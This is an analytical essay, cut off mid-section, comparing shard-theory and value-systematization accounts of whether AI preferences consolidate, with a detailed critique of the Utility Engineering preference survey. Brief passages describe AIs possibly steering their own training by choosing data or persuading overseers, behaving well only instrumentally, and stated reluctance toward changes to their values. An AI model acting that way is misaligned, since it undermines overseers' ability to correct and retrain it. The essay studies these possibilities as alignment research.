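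Ruthenis replied that people with conflicting rules hesitate and then choose rather than freezing, as if they were maximising the sum of two utility functions. Ngo answered that the result depends heavily on details that nothing has fixed. Suppose a nurse asks for a dose in an emergency. Urgency favours a brief answer with strength 2 and medical vocabulary favours a thorough one with strength 3, so the assistant is thorough. If only one of these influences was ever active at a time in training, then training didn't settle their relative strengths. Doubling the strength of urgency would have made little difference to the choices that training rewarded, but it would make the answer to the nurse brief.

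This supports Ngo's claim that separate preferences are underdefined, but not his conclusion that agents will merge them. One commenter asked why an agent shouldn't follow whichever preference feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Another suggested adding an exception for each conflict, and compared this to chess players, whose rules become more fine-grained and full of exceptions as they improve. Adding exceptions would resolve conflicts by making preferences more numerous and specific. To rule this out, Ngo has to assume that agents care a good deal about simplicity, and he said he thought most strongly do. Ruthenis doubted that even people care about it so strongly. He pointed out that "the simplest values are no values", and that the desire for simplicity would have to outweigh the values it replaced.

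Ruthenis's argument that X, Y and Z would survive holds only if the agent can tell its ends from its means and control how it changes, and a network in training may be able to do neither. He dismissed explanations based on gradient descent because people systematize their preferences mainly when they do moral philosophy, not through blind training. This difference makes the human examples weaker evidence about networks, but the weight-decay argument doesn't depend on them.

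Other commenters doubted that people change their values by systematizing them. One said that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind seems to be in conflict with other parts. Another said that the simplified rule describes a person's values without changing them. If the same is true of AI models, a model could sincerely describe itself as having one broad value while many narrow preferences still drove its choices.

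### Bargaining between old goals and new ones

Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* also argues that capable agents end up with a single goal that governs all their behaviour, because a greedy training process pushes them towards one. It accepts that shard theory seems to describe a real stage on the way.

Ngo's later paper, *Coalitional agency* (2024), gives existing goals more power to resist systematizing. It treats each goal as something like an agent that protects its own interests, and systematizing as one more goal that has to bargain with the rest. A goal that gained influence early may keep it even when other goals have far more intelligence at their disposal, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect his behaviour. Goals can still change under bargaining. Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main aim is to get to heaven and who later concludes that heaven doesn't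 exist. Keeping the aim unchanged would mean planning around increasingly convoluted hypotheticals, so the believer would sensibly drop it or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

In this account, an agent converges on one extremely simple goal only if its desire to systematize has unlimited bargaining power. Ngo acknowledged the objection that gradient descent might change an AI's goals regardless of any bargain those goals had reached. He answered that AIs could eventually influence their own training, for instance by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge. He called these ideas speculative and vague.

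*Distributed vs centralized agents* (Ngo, 2026) describes a trade-off between centralised agents, whose parts are directed by a centre, and distributed agents, whose parts act more independently. Centralised agents are more efficient, which Ngo links to coherence, while distributed agents are more robust in situations that nobody predicted. Ngo wants to understand how an agent could be both, but doesn't yet have a formal definition of a distributed agent. He also notes that Yudkowsky disagrees with how much Ngo emphasises compression, the idea behind Ngo's argument from simplicity.

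In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with "goal-models". A goal-model represents how an agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the agent thinks the world is. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep", and favours approaches in which an agent resolves most inconsistencies locally. Such an agent could remove many conflicts among its preferences without merging them all into one.

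## What does each view predict as models grow and train longer?

Both views predict that more capable models will answer a fixed set of questions more consistently. In situations that training never covered, the consolidation view still predicts that consistency will rise, while the reinforcement view predicts a rise or a fall depending on the training data. A third forecast, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory (2023), is that more intelligent systems will behave less coherently.

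### Forecasts from the reinforcement view

The reinforcement view doesn't rule out consolidation. In the two-context example, a reward for a coding answer changed the answers about medicine because the two contexts shared a weight. A larger network could have more overlap between contexts or less. With more units, it can represent features that many contexts share, such as how much the user already knows, and a preference linked to such a feature will spread across those contexts. It can also represent differences that a smaller network doesn't, such as whether a nurse or a patient is asking about a dose. A reward for answering the nurse briefly then doesn't have to affect the answer to the patient.

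Suppose a reward raises the score for a brief answer about code by 1. If the overlap between coding questions and lease questions is 0.9, the score for a brief answer about a lease rises by 0.9, and the chance of a brief answer goes from 0.50 to 0.71. If the overlap is 0.1, the chance reaches only 0.52. We can't tell which overlap to expect just from knowing that a model is larger. If users reward the same kind of answer to nurses and patients, training puts little pressure on the model to separate the two groups, but if they reward different answers, training will strengthen whatever features distinguish them.

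*Shard Theory* predicts that longer training will give a simple learner broader preferences but also more of them, which is easy to confuse with consolidation. Udell expects such a learner to pick up many stand-ins for reward, because each reward strengthens everything the network was doing shortly beforehand. With enough training, any stand-in that the network can represent and that brings in a little extra reward gains some lasting influence. These influences also link up and come to respond to more cues.

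Pope described a related effect on the podcast AXRP. Researchers trained a network to judge whether points lay inside a circle, then corrected its answer for one point near the edge. This tended to change the radius of the whole learned circle rather than add a small bump around that point. Pope concluded that the data largely determine how a network generalises. For preferences, this suggests that later rewards will reinforce whatever pattern the earlier ones had in common. Longer training would then consolidate the assistant's preferences if that pattern was "help this user", but entrench the division between them if it was "brief on code, thorough on medicine".

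Pope once expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them, which would bring an agent close to maximising a single utility function. He now thinks this would take far too much computation. To weigh its shards properly, the agent would have to predict which contexts it will meet, and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with the number of features that distinguish them. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion contexts. Daniel Filan, his interviewer, suggested that many simple influences might still add up to something that maximises utility. Pope replied that any such utility function would be extremely complicated, so he wouldn't expect a few broad preferences to describe even a coherent agent. He expects shard theory to fit most systems that people could build with deep learning.

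Pope counts an agent's own thoughts as part of its context, so in his view more reasoning time changes which preferences are active. He and Filan discussed a person who wants to stay fit and keeps Oreos out of sight because he knows he would eat them if he saw them. A model might similarly state one preference after long reflection and act on another when a familiar cue appears during a task.

### Forecasts from the consolidation view

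If preferences consolidate, a model should be consistent even when a situation combines contexts that never appeared together in training. The nurse's emergency is such a situation if training covered urgent questions and medical questions only separately. Separate preferences for each kind of question would not determine how long the answer should be, but an assistant that prefers whatever helps the user should be brief. This prediction is an inference from Ngo's definition in *Value systematization*.

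Ngo's idea is consistent with either a sudden or a gradual change. He summed it up as "grokking values", and grokking can be sudden. But he also said that one possible result, in which an AI comes to behave well only as a means to other ends, could develop fairly continuously.

Ngo's account predicts the effect of longer training more firmly than the effect of larger models. Longer training gives weight decay more time to shrink separate preferences. A larger network has more room to keep them, but it may also have more concepts, which would make it more likely to have one that covers several of its old values. Ngo expected developers to add further pressures towards simplicity, because these help models apply their skills to new tasks. If developers did this while also making models larger, preferences could consolidate from one generation to the next for reasons other than size.

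Ngo also suggested how reasoning might favour simpler values. If training rewards AIs for accurately describing their intentions before they start a task, they may come to favour intentions that are quick to explain and justify, and training could then build those intentions into the weights. He pointed out that unsystematic values can slow decisions, as when religious scholars debate at length how a rule applies to modern life. An agent with a broad value can work out useful habits once and then mostly rely on them. A model whose preferences have consolidated should therefore need less reasoning to settle conflicts between its older preferences.

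### The forecasts side by side

In the table, "stated" marks forecasts that Ngo, Pope or Udell made themselves, sometimes about people or learning agents in general. The other entries are inferences from the two mechanisms.

| Change | View | Answers to fixed questions | Answers when questions or contexts change | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Reinforcement | More consistent | More or less consistent, depending on which contexts share features and rewards | Depends on which preferences the situation activates (stated) |
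| Larger models | Consolidation | More consistent | Probably more consistent, though spare capacity weakens the effect | More choices follow one broad preference |
| Longer training | Reinforcement | More consistent | Preferences respond to more cues (stated), but stay divided where rewards differed | More preferences have some influence (stated) |
| Longer training | Consolidation | More consistent | More consistent, even in new combinations of contexts, possibly in steps | Older preferences lose out where they conflict with the broad one (stated) |
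| More reasoning time | Reinforcement | More consistent if the reasoning raises the same points each time | Varies with the thoughts that each context prompts | A familiar cue may override a considered choice (stated) |
| More reasoning time | Consolidation | More consistent | More consistent, as the model works out what its broad preference implies | Matches considered answers more often |

Both views predict that models will give steadier answers to a fixed set of questions as they become more capable, but for different reasons. On the consolidation view, one broad preference increasingly determines the answers. On the reinforcement view, a survey activates the same few preferences every time, and a more capable model makes fewer mistakes in reading the questions and comparing the options, so its answers would become steadier even if none of its preferences had merged.

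### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI would be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. He observed that people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing another clear goal, and small changes in wording can change what they do. He also argued that pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

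His evidence was a survey of 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. One group then ranked the list by intelligence and another by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. He also suggested that cleverer creatures may only seem less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions.

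A more capable agent can be more effective even if it is less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would bring 30 to the goal, while an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% would bring 8.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the theory into a forecast that researchers can measure. They had models attempt each task many times and divided the errors into bias, which reflects a consistent mistake, and variance, which reflects differences between attempts:

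error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. One reason to expect it to rise on long tasks is that variation accumulates from step to step unless something corrects it, and an AI acting in the real world often can't undo its actions. Hägele and colleagues also argued that systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of the systems a network could become. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) countered with an argument from the language model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training produces them.

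Hägele and colleagues expected error-incoherence to fall instead when developers specify the training objective badly. As the model improves, both its variance and its departures from the objective should shrink towards zero. Most of the remaining error would then come from the gap between the objective and what the developers wanted.

Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether preferences have merged. An assistant that always answers beginners too briefly makes the same mistake every time, so its error-incoherence is zero even if its preference for brevity is tied to code. A high value also doesn't mean that a model fails often. The 2026 critique described a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, which hardly errs but has an error-incoherence of almost 1. One commenter, replying on behalf of the paper, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and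 suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

Another commenter on the critique distinguished two meanings of coherence. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together, and "relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. A student who learns new theorems from a textbook without connecting them to the rest of mathematics becomes more capable but less coherent in the relative sense. A model could complete longer tasks than its predecessor even if its preferences fit together less well, so success on long tasks doesn't refute Sohl-Dickstein's theory.

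### Why shared predictions settle little

Suppose researchers find that larger models answer a fixed survey more consistently. For illustration, give this trend a probability of 0.9 if the consolidation view is right and 0.7 if the reinforcement view is right. By Bayes' rule, seeing the trend changes the odds in favour of consolidation to

new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ old odds × 1.3.

Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely, and considered no others, would now give the consolidation view a 56% chance. If a different test instead gave a result that was 80% likely under the consolidation view and 20% likely under the reinforcement view, that person's odds would rise from even to 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

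Five or six independent findings of the weaker kind would be needed to match the stronger test. Giving the same survey to more models adds less evidence than it seems to, because the models learn from similar text and one explanation may account for all their answers. With these probabilities, the absence of the trend would have been more informative than its presence. Its absence has a probability of 0.1 on the consolidation view and 0.3 on the reinforcement view, so it would have divided the odds in favour of consolidation by 3.

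A stronger test would use a situation where the two views predict different behaviour. For example, researchers could tell the assistant that a patient reads its answers on a pager that shows only forty words, but not ask it to be brief. If its thorough medical answers come from a broader preference for helping the user, it should shorten them at once. If they come from a preference tied to medical vocabulary, it should mostly stay thorough until new rewards change that preference. A single case would be weak evidence, since the assistant may have learned separately to write less for small screens. Researchers would need to test it with many unfamiliar facts, some favouring shorter answers and others longer ones.

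### What would count against each view

Experiments on preferences could refute the reinforcement view's claims about the combined effect of many updates, but not its update formula, which describes what the training algorithm does. Udell contrasts shard theory with the idea that a network learns a single, more or less random stand-in for reward. It would count heavily against shard theory if agents trained on varied tasks regularly ended up with a single aim of this kind. So would preferences that respond to cues unrelated to the situations where they were rewarded, such as the assistant becoming brief whenever a user mentioned the weather.

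The weakness of the reinforcement view is that "context" can mean almost anything. A supporter can describe a preference that applies everywhere as one whose context is always present. When Filan pointed out that he is a vegan and that abstract principles do affect what he orders, Pope called him unusual but suggested that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which could lead them to extend moral concern to animals. A learned preference for symmetry would have much the same effect as Ngo's desire to systematize, so shard theory could accommodate a good deal of consolidation. Researchers could make the view easier to test by measuring how much contexts overlap inside a network and using this to predict how far a new preference will spread.

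The consolidation view would lose support if developers could still change preferences one at a time in models that had trained for a long time on varied tasks. For example, retraining such a model to give brief medical answers would not affect its answers on other subjects. It would also count against the view if describing the choices of more capable models took longer lists of exceptions. A fall in the number of preferences wouldn't be enough to confirm the view, because an agent might just delete a preference that its others always outweigh, as Thane Ruthenis noted in the comments on *Value systematization*.

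Ngo's account can also explain away most failures of its prediction. If preferences stay separate, conservatism may have outweighed simplicity, or the model may not yet have received the inputs that would cause them to merge. If preferences become narrower, that may be value concretization.

Sohl-Dickstein was more explicit about what would count against his theory. If intelligence and coherence began to rise together, he wrote, we should worry about AI systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal. He also wrote that the theory might hold only up to some level of intelligence, after which systems use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent. Coherence that rises with intelligence could therefore mean either that the theory was wrong or that models had passed that level.

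The reinforcement and consolidation views are both currently loose enough to fit almost any result about consistency across contexts. If only one of them gave a definite forecast, a correct forecast would still be evidence for that view over the other. Suppose the reinforcement view implies only that consistency may rise or fall, so that each result has a probability of about 0.5. If a rise has a probability of 0.8 under the consolidation view, each independent rise multiplies the odds in favour of consolidation by 1.6, and each independent fall multiplies them by 0.4.

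This works only if supporters commit to their forecasts before they see the results. Turner's team did so for a network trained to find cheese in mazes. *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which Turner posted under the username TurnTrout, explains that each member recorded predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias. For consolidation in language models, such a forecast would name the broad preference, the contexts it should govern and how much training it should take to appear.

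## Do larger language models state more coherent preferences?

Among the language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on the MMLU exam gave answers that more closely fit a single ranking of outcomes. They also chose more decisively, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. Nearly all of this evidence comes from a survey in which models picked between two written outcomes, so the study's conclusion that language models have value systems needs further argument.

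### How the survey worked

The survey covered 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. Some involved the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others involved the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model each question 20 times, 10 with the options in each order, and recorded how often it picked each outcome.

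The researchers asked each model to compare the outcomes in 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, or 7%. After a first random batch, they mostly chose pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons so far. They then tested the results on other pairs, drawn at random, so that the focus on closely valued outcomes would not distort the test.

The study reports results for 18 open models, including several from the Llama and Qwen families, and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conference version lists 28 open models, so it is unclear how many models each result is based on. All the listed models are chat models that had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether their rankings came from pretraining or post-training.

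Swapping the options matters because models sometimes give the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to choose. The example fits this explanation well, since GPT-4o repeated "A" only at the sum where a ranking would put the two options close to a tie. They also found that averaging over the two orders made many models' answers easier to describe with utilities. But averaging counts an apparent contradiction, choosing x over y and then y over x, as a tie.

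### The Thurstonian utility model

To turn these answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next. For outcome x, this quantity has a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx². The language model picks x over y whenever x's utility happens to be the higher of the two, which has the probability

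P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Suppose that receiving $5,000 has a mean utility of 1.0, receiving a coffee mug has a mean utility of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.25. The difference in means is 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 0.71, so the ratio is 0.85 and the probability of choosing the money is 0.80. The language model should pick the money in about 16 of its 20 answers.

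If a kayak has a mean of 0 and the same variance, the formula predicts that the language model will pick the mug over the kayak 71% of the time and the money over the kayak 92% of the time. If we knew the variances, we could work out the gaps between the means from the first two comparisons and then check the third. The study did this on a large scale. It estimated 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome) and used them to predict answers about pairs it had held back.

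Like any utility function, the Thurstonian model can't represent a preference cycle, so it will be wrong about at least one pair in every cycle.

### Fit, confidence and cycles

The table gives each measure's correlation with MMLU scores in the first preprint, from February 2025, and in the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. A value near 1 means the measure rises steadily as MMLU scores rise, and a value near −1 means it falls steadily.

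| Measure | First preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utility model | −0.77 (loss) | 0.76 (accuracy) |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Log probability of a cycle | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Expected-utility error, odds stated | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| Expected-utility error, odds not stated | −0.77 | −0.68 |
| Instrumentality loss | −0.66 | −0.56 |
| Instrumentality loss, unrealistic odds | No figure | 0.13 |
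| Choosing the top-rated outcome in open questions | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The preprint measures fit by the utility model's loss, which is high when the utility model gives a low probability to the language model's choices. This loss also falls when the language model becomes more decisive. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0.69 if the language model picks each option half the time, but only 0.06 if it picks one option 99% of the time. The conference version instead reports accuracy, the share of held-back pairs for which the utilities correctly predict which option the language model chose more often. Accuracy was 92.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

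Confidence is the average share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random model, which exceeds 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. They acknowledge that confidence alone doesn't show coherence, since a language model could be perfectly confident about every pair and still have many preference cycles.

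To measure cycles, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the language model's choices were to form a cycle. They report that this probability fell below 1% in the largest models. However, the conference version gives GPT-4o a log probability of −1.61, which is about 2.5% on the chart's base-10 scale. That is well below the random model's figure of about 33%, but above the reported 1%.

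These correlations are less precise than they look. If the results came from 23 independent models, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.90. But many of the models belong to the same families and probably share much of their training, so they provide weaker evidence than 23 independent models would. The study also describes its trends as effects of scale, although it plotted them against exam scores. Comparing only the seven Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would better separate the effect of size from differences between developers.

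### Gambles

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, to test whether models value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Suppose a model's answers give $100 a utility of 0.6 and getting nothing a utility of −0.4. The gamble should then have a utility of 0.1. If the model's answers put it at 0.3, the expected-utility error is 0.2. This error was smaller in models with higher exam scores.

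The trend was weaker for uncertain events with no stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. A model needs sensible beliefs about the election to pass this test, because the question gives no probabilities to multiply. Better knowledge could therefore reduce the error even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

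### Means and ends

The study also tested whether models value some situations because of what they lead to. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If promotion is worth 1 to the model and burnout is worth 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2.

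For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues assigned the two endings the values that best explained the model's utilities for all four situations. The instrumentality loss is the error that remains after this fit. It was lower for models with higher exam scores, but this was one of the weaker trends.

As a control, they replaced the odds with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The loss was then much higher, and its correlation with exam scores was only 0.13. This shows that the method doesn't find a means-end pattern in every set of answers. According to the preprint, the result suggests that models reason about causes, but the conference version says only that causal links between outcomes underpin models' utilities "in some cases". The caution seems right, because a model might have learned from its training text that people approve of both hard work and promotion,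 and so rate both highly without valuing one as a means to the other.

### Open questions

In the test closest to ordinary use, models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The researchers checked whether each answer matched the option with the highest utility in the survey. Models with higher exam scores tended to match more often, and the largest models did so more than 60% of the time.

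This result extends the consistency beyond a choice between "A" and "B". But even the largest models named something other than their top-rated option in many cases, and naming a painting is still a statement about a hypothetical choice. An overview in the first preprint describes models as "consistently" picking the outcome they rate highest, but a match rate of just over 60% is too low to support that. In discussing the result, the conference version more cautiously describes models' values as "correlated with their behavior".

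### Looking inside the models

A ranking that fits a model's answers might exist only in the researchers' description of them. To look for the ranking inside the network, Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They showed the network one outcome at a time and trained the probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. They reported results for Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

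For the smallest models, the probes predicted choices little better than chance. As models grew, the probes' accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the answers. The largest Llama model therefore seems to contain information about an outcome's utility even when the outcome appears alone.

This is the study's best evidence that the ranking is more than a convenient summary, but a probe can't show what the network does with the information. The probe might be detecting how good most people would consider the outcome, which a model needs to represent to predict text. To test whether the model's choices depend on this information, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether the choices change.

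### Why rankings became more alike

More capable models also gave more similar rankings, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues compared each model's utilities with those of the four models closest to it in exam score. The utilities differed less among higher-scoring models, with a correlation of −0.98 between score and spread. The researchers suggest that overlapping pretraining data made the models more alike.

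Noise probably explains part of this convergence. Suppose two weak models have the same underlying ranking, but half the variation in each one's estimated utilities is random. Their estimates would have a correlation of 0.5. As the noise shrank, the models would appear to converge even though their rankings had never differed. The study also notes that models may make different assumptions about the current state of the world. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may place little value on hearing that it has been.

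If pretraining does explain the similarity, the survey may reveal more about what models absorbed from text than about preferences they learned from reward. Preferences could still consolidate during pretraining, but the cause would then have to be how networks learn to predict text, rather than rewards from different contexts coming under one aim.

### Inconsistencies behind the rankings

Some of the study's findings show inconsistency that a good overall fit can hide. The researchers asked GPT-4o about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to its utilities for each country. The curves implied that the model would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Yet models deny valuing one group's lives above another's when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues think the survey uncovers an implicit value that the direct answer conceals. On the reinforcement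 view, the two kinds of question may instead activate different preferences, and a preference for equal treatment may influence only the direct answer.

In another test, models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. The choices of more capable models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better, as human choices often do. Preferences that follow such a curve can reverse over time. Suppose a model divides the value of a sum n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $100 now to $115 in two months, because the later sum is worth $96 to it today. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth $45 and $48, so it prefers the $115. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $100 again. An agent can therefore reverse its own plans even if its preferences are transitive at any given time.

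More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal was large. This resembles what Ngo calls conservatism, but it is only a stated preference. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

The survey answers were easy to change. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to match the votes of simulated US citizens, and its agreement with the majority on held-back questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training and held-back questions used the same 373 outcomes, so most of this improvement could come from learning how the citizens ranked those outcomes. The experiment didn't test whether the training also changed the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks, as it should if survey answers and other behaviour came from one broad preference.

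### What the study concluded

In the first preprint, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models form coherent value systems that grow stronger with scale, suggesting "the emergence of genuine internal utilities". The conference version drops the word "genuine" and adds the random model and a section on limitations, but it still says that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values". A later revision dropped the claim that larger models are slightly more drawn to non-coercive forms of power, and found no clear trend.

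The measurements support the narrower conclusion that models with higher exam scores answer a survey more consistently. The consolidation and reinforcement views both predict this, so the main trend does little to distinguish them. The results on gambles are stronger evidence of coherent preferences because they relate answers to different kinds of question, but a model could also improve on this test by handling probabilities better.

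Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the prompt altered the rankings. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different wording and labels, and after long software-engineering logs. The result with the logs suggests that exposure to code alone doesn't switch these models to another set of preferences, although they were still answering a survey question. Two models are too few to show whether this stability increases with capability.

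The newest models in the study date from 2024. Its code and data are public, and researchers repeated the elicitation in 2026. Testing whether the trend continues in newer models would also require a harder benchmark than MMLU, because the study's best models already scored close to 90% on it.

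## Could something other than consolidation explain the trend?

Models could answer surveys more consistently without any of their preferences merging. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, lose a bias toward answering "A", know more about what people value, play its assistant character more consistently, or break ties more predictably. Most of these explanations are alternatives to consolidation, but a more consistent character could be a form of it.

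### Fewer slips in a fixed ranking

Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z. In each choice it follows this ranking with probability q and otherwise slips, independently of its other choices. Its three choices can form a cycle in two ways. It may follow the ranking on x against y and on y against z but slip on x against z, which has probability q²(1 − q). Or it may slip on x against y and on y against z but follow the ranking on x against z, which has probability q(1 − q)². The chance of a cycle is therefore

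q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

The chance of a cycle is 25% at q = 0.5, where the model answers at random, 9% at q = 0.9 and 1% at q = 0.99. Cycles can therefore almost disappear as q rises, even if the ranking doesn't change.

Slips are more likely when two outcomes are close in value, which makes cycles rarer than the formula suggests. In the earlier example with the money, the mug and the kayak, the language model follows its ranking 80%, 71% and 92% of the time in the three comparisons, or 81% on average. If slips were equally likely in every comparison, its choices would form a cycle 15% of the time, but with these probabilities they do so 10% of the time. The same effect may explain why GPT-4o's choices formed cycles only about 2.5% of the time, when the formula predicts 8.8% from its confidence of 90.3%. The study must also measure cycles slightly differently, since its random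 model formed them about 33% of the time rather than the 25% the formula gives.

If slips explain the trend, confidence, the number of cycles and the fit of the utility model should all improve together, as they did. The study's correlations for these measures are then closer to one finding than to three. A small model's ranking should also match that of a larger model from the same family once researchers allow for noise. If r is the correlation between the two models' estimated utilities, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between repeated estimates for each model, the correlation between the underlying utilities is roughly r / √(ρ₁ρ₂). With r = 0.6, ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.9, this is 0.89. A result near 1 would support the noise explanation, while a much lower one would show that the ranking itself had changed, though not why.

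It is hard to separate noise from preferences within a single survey, because doubling every utility has the same effect on choices as halving the noise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate both from fifteen kinds of choice test. For two options, its rule for these tests amounts to

P(x over y) = (1 − ε) σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) + ε/2,

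where β measures how closely choices follow the utilities and ε is the share of answers that ignore them. With no such lapses, a utility gap of 0.5 leads the model to choose x 62% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 6. If a larger model differed from a smaller one only in β and ε, noise would explain the whole difference between them.

Noise can't explain inconsistency that remains after averaging. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single dollar value for each item could reproduce a language model's average judgments, and concludes that the judgments are not self-consistent. The judgments were about what a described person would prefer, not the model's own preferences, but they suggest that some inconsistency in language models is systematic.

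Apparent slips could also come from conflicts between narrow preferences. If one preference favours helping strangers and another favours receiving money, small differences in wording might determine which one the model follows. Merging the two preferences would then make the model's answers more consistent, so the drop in noise would be a result of consolidation rather than an alternative explanation. Researchers could check whether a small model's reversals cluster on pairs that set two particular concerns against each other or occur equally often among all pairs of similar value.

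### The habit of answering "A"

A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time once researchers average over both orders, so it seems to have no preferences. Suppose a model gives an automatic "A" in a share h of its answers and otherwise follows its ranking perfectly. It always picks its preferred outcome when that outcome is option A, and picks it with probability 1 − h when it is option B, for an average of 1 − h/2. If the order varies at random from one comparison to the next, 1 − h/2 replaces q in the formula for cycles.

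| Automatic "A" answers | Answers favouring the preferred outcome | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 19% |
| 20% | 90% | 9% |
| 2% | 99% | 1% |

A model that stops habitually choosing one letter, whichever outcome it labels, appears to gain coherent preferences, although it may have had the same ranking all along. This explanation competes with consolidation because the habit is not a preference about outcomes. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* reports that such order effects become rarer in larger models.

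Mazeika and colleagues reply that models answer "A" to express indifference. If so, a model that outgrows the habit has fewer ties. But Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that order effects can hide real preferences. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room, showing each pair in both orders. At temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer, all three models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in each of four quality tiers of colour, which looks like indifference. But at temperature 1, which makes the answers more random, eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier showed a statistically significant preference.

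Yin and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A model values colour a at 5 and colour b at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, it always picks whichever colour comes first. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, it picks b 87.5% of the time when b comes first and 37.5% when b comes second, or 62.5% overall. They also found that models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, which a simple rule for breaking ties wouldn't explain.

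Mazeika and colleagues used temperature 1, so their survey could detect some of these hidden preferences. It would still miss them wherever a model's habit of choosing by position was strong enough to determine its answers despite the added randomness. If this happened more often in weaker models, those models had more coherent preferences than the survey suggested, and the trend with capability is partly a measurement error.

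Open questions have no answer letters for a model to favour, yet more capable models' answers to these also matched their utilities more often. That doesn't fully rule out a letter habit as an explanation, because the researchers compared the open answers with utilities from the survey. If the habit distorted those utilities, a weak model's open answers would match them less often even if the answers followed the model's real ranking.

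### Better knowledge of what people value

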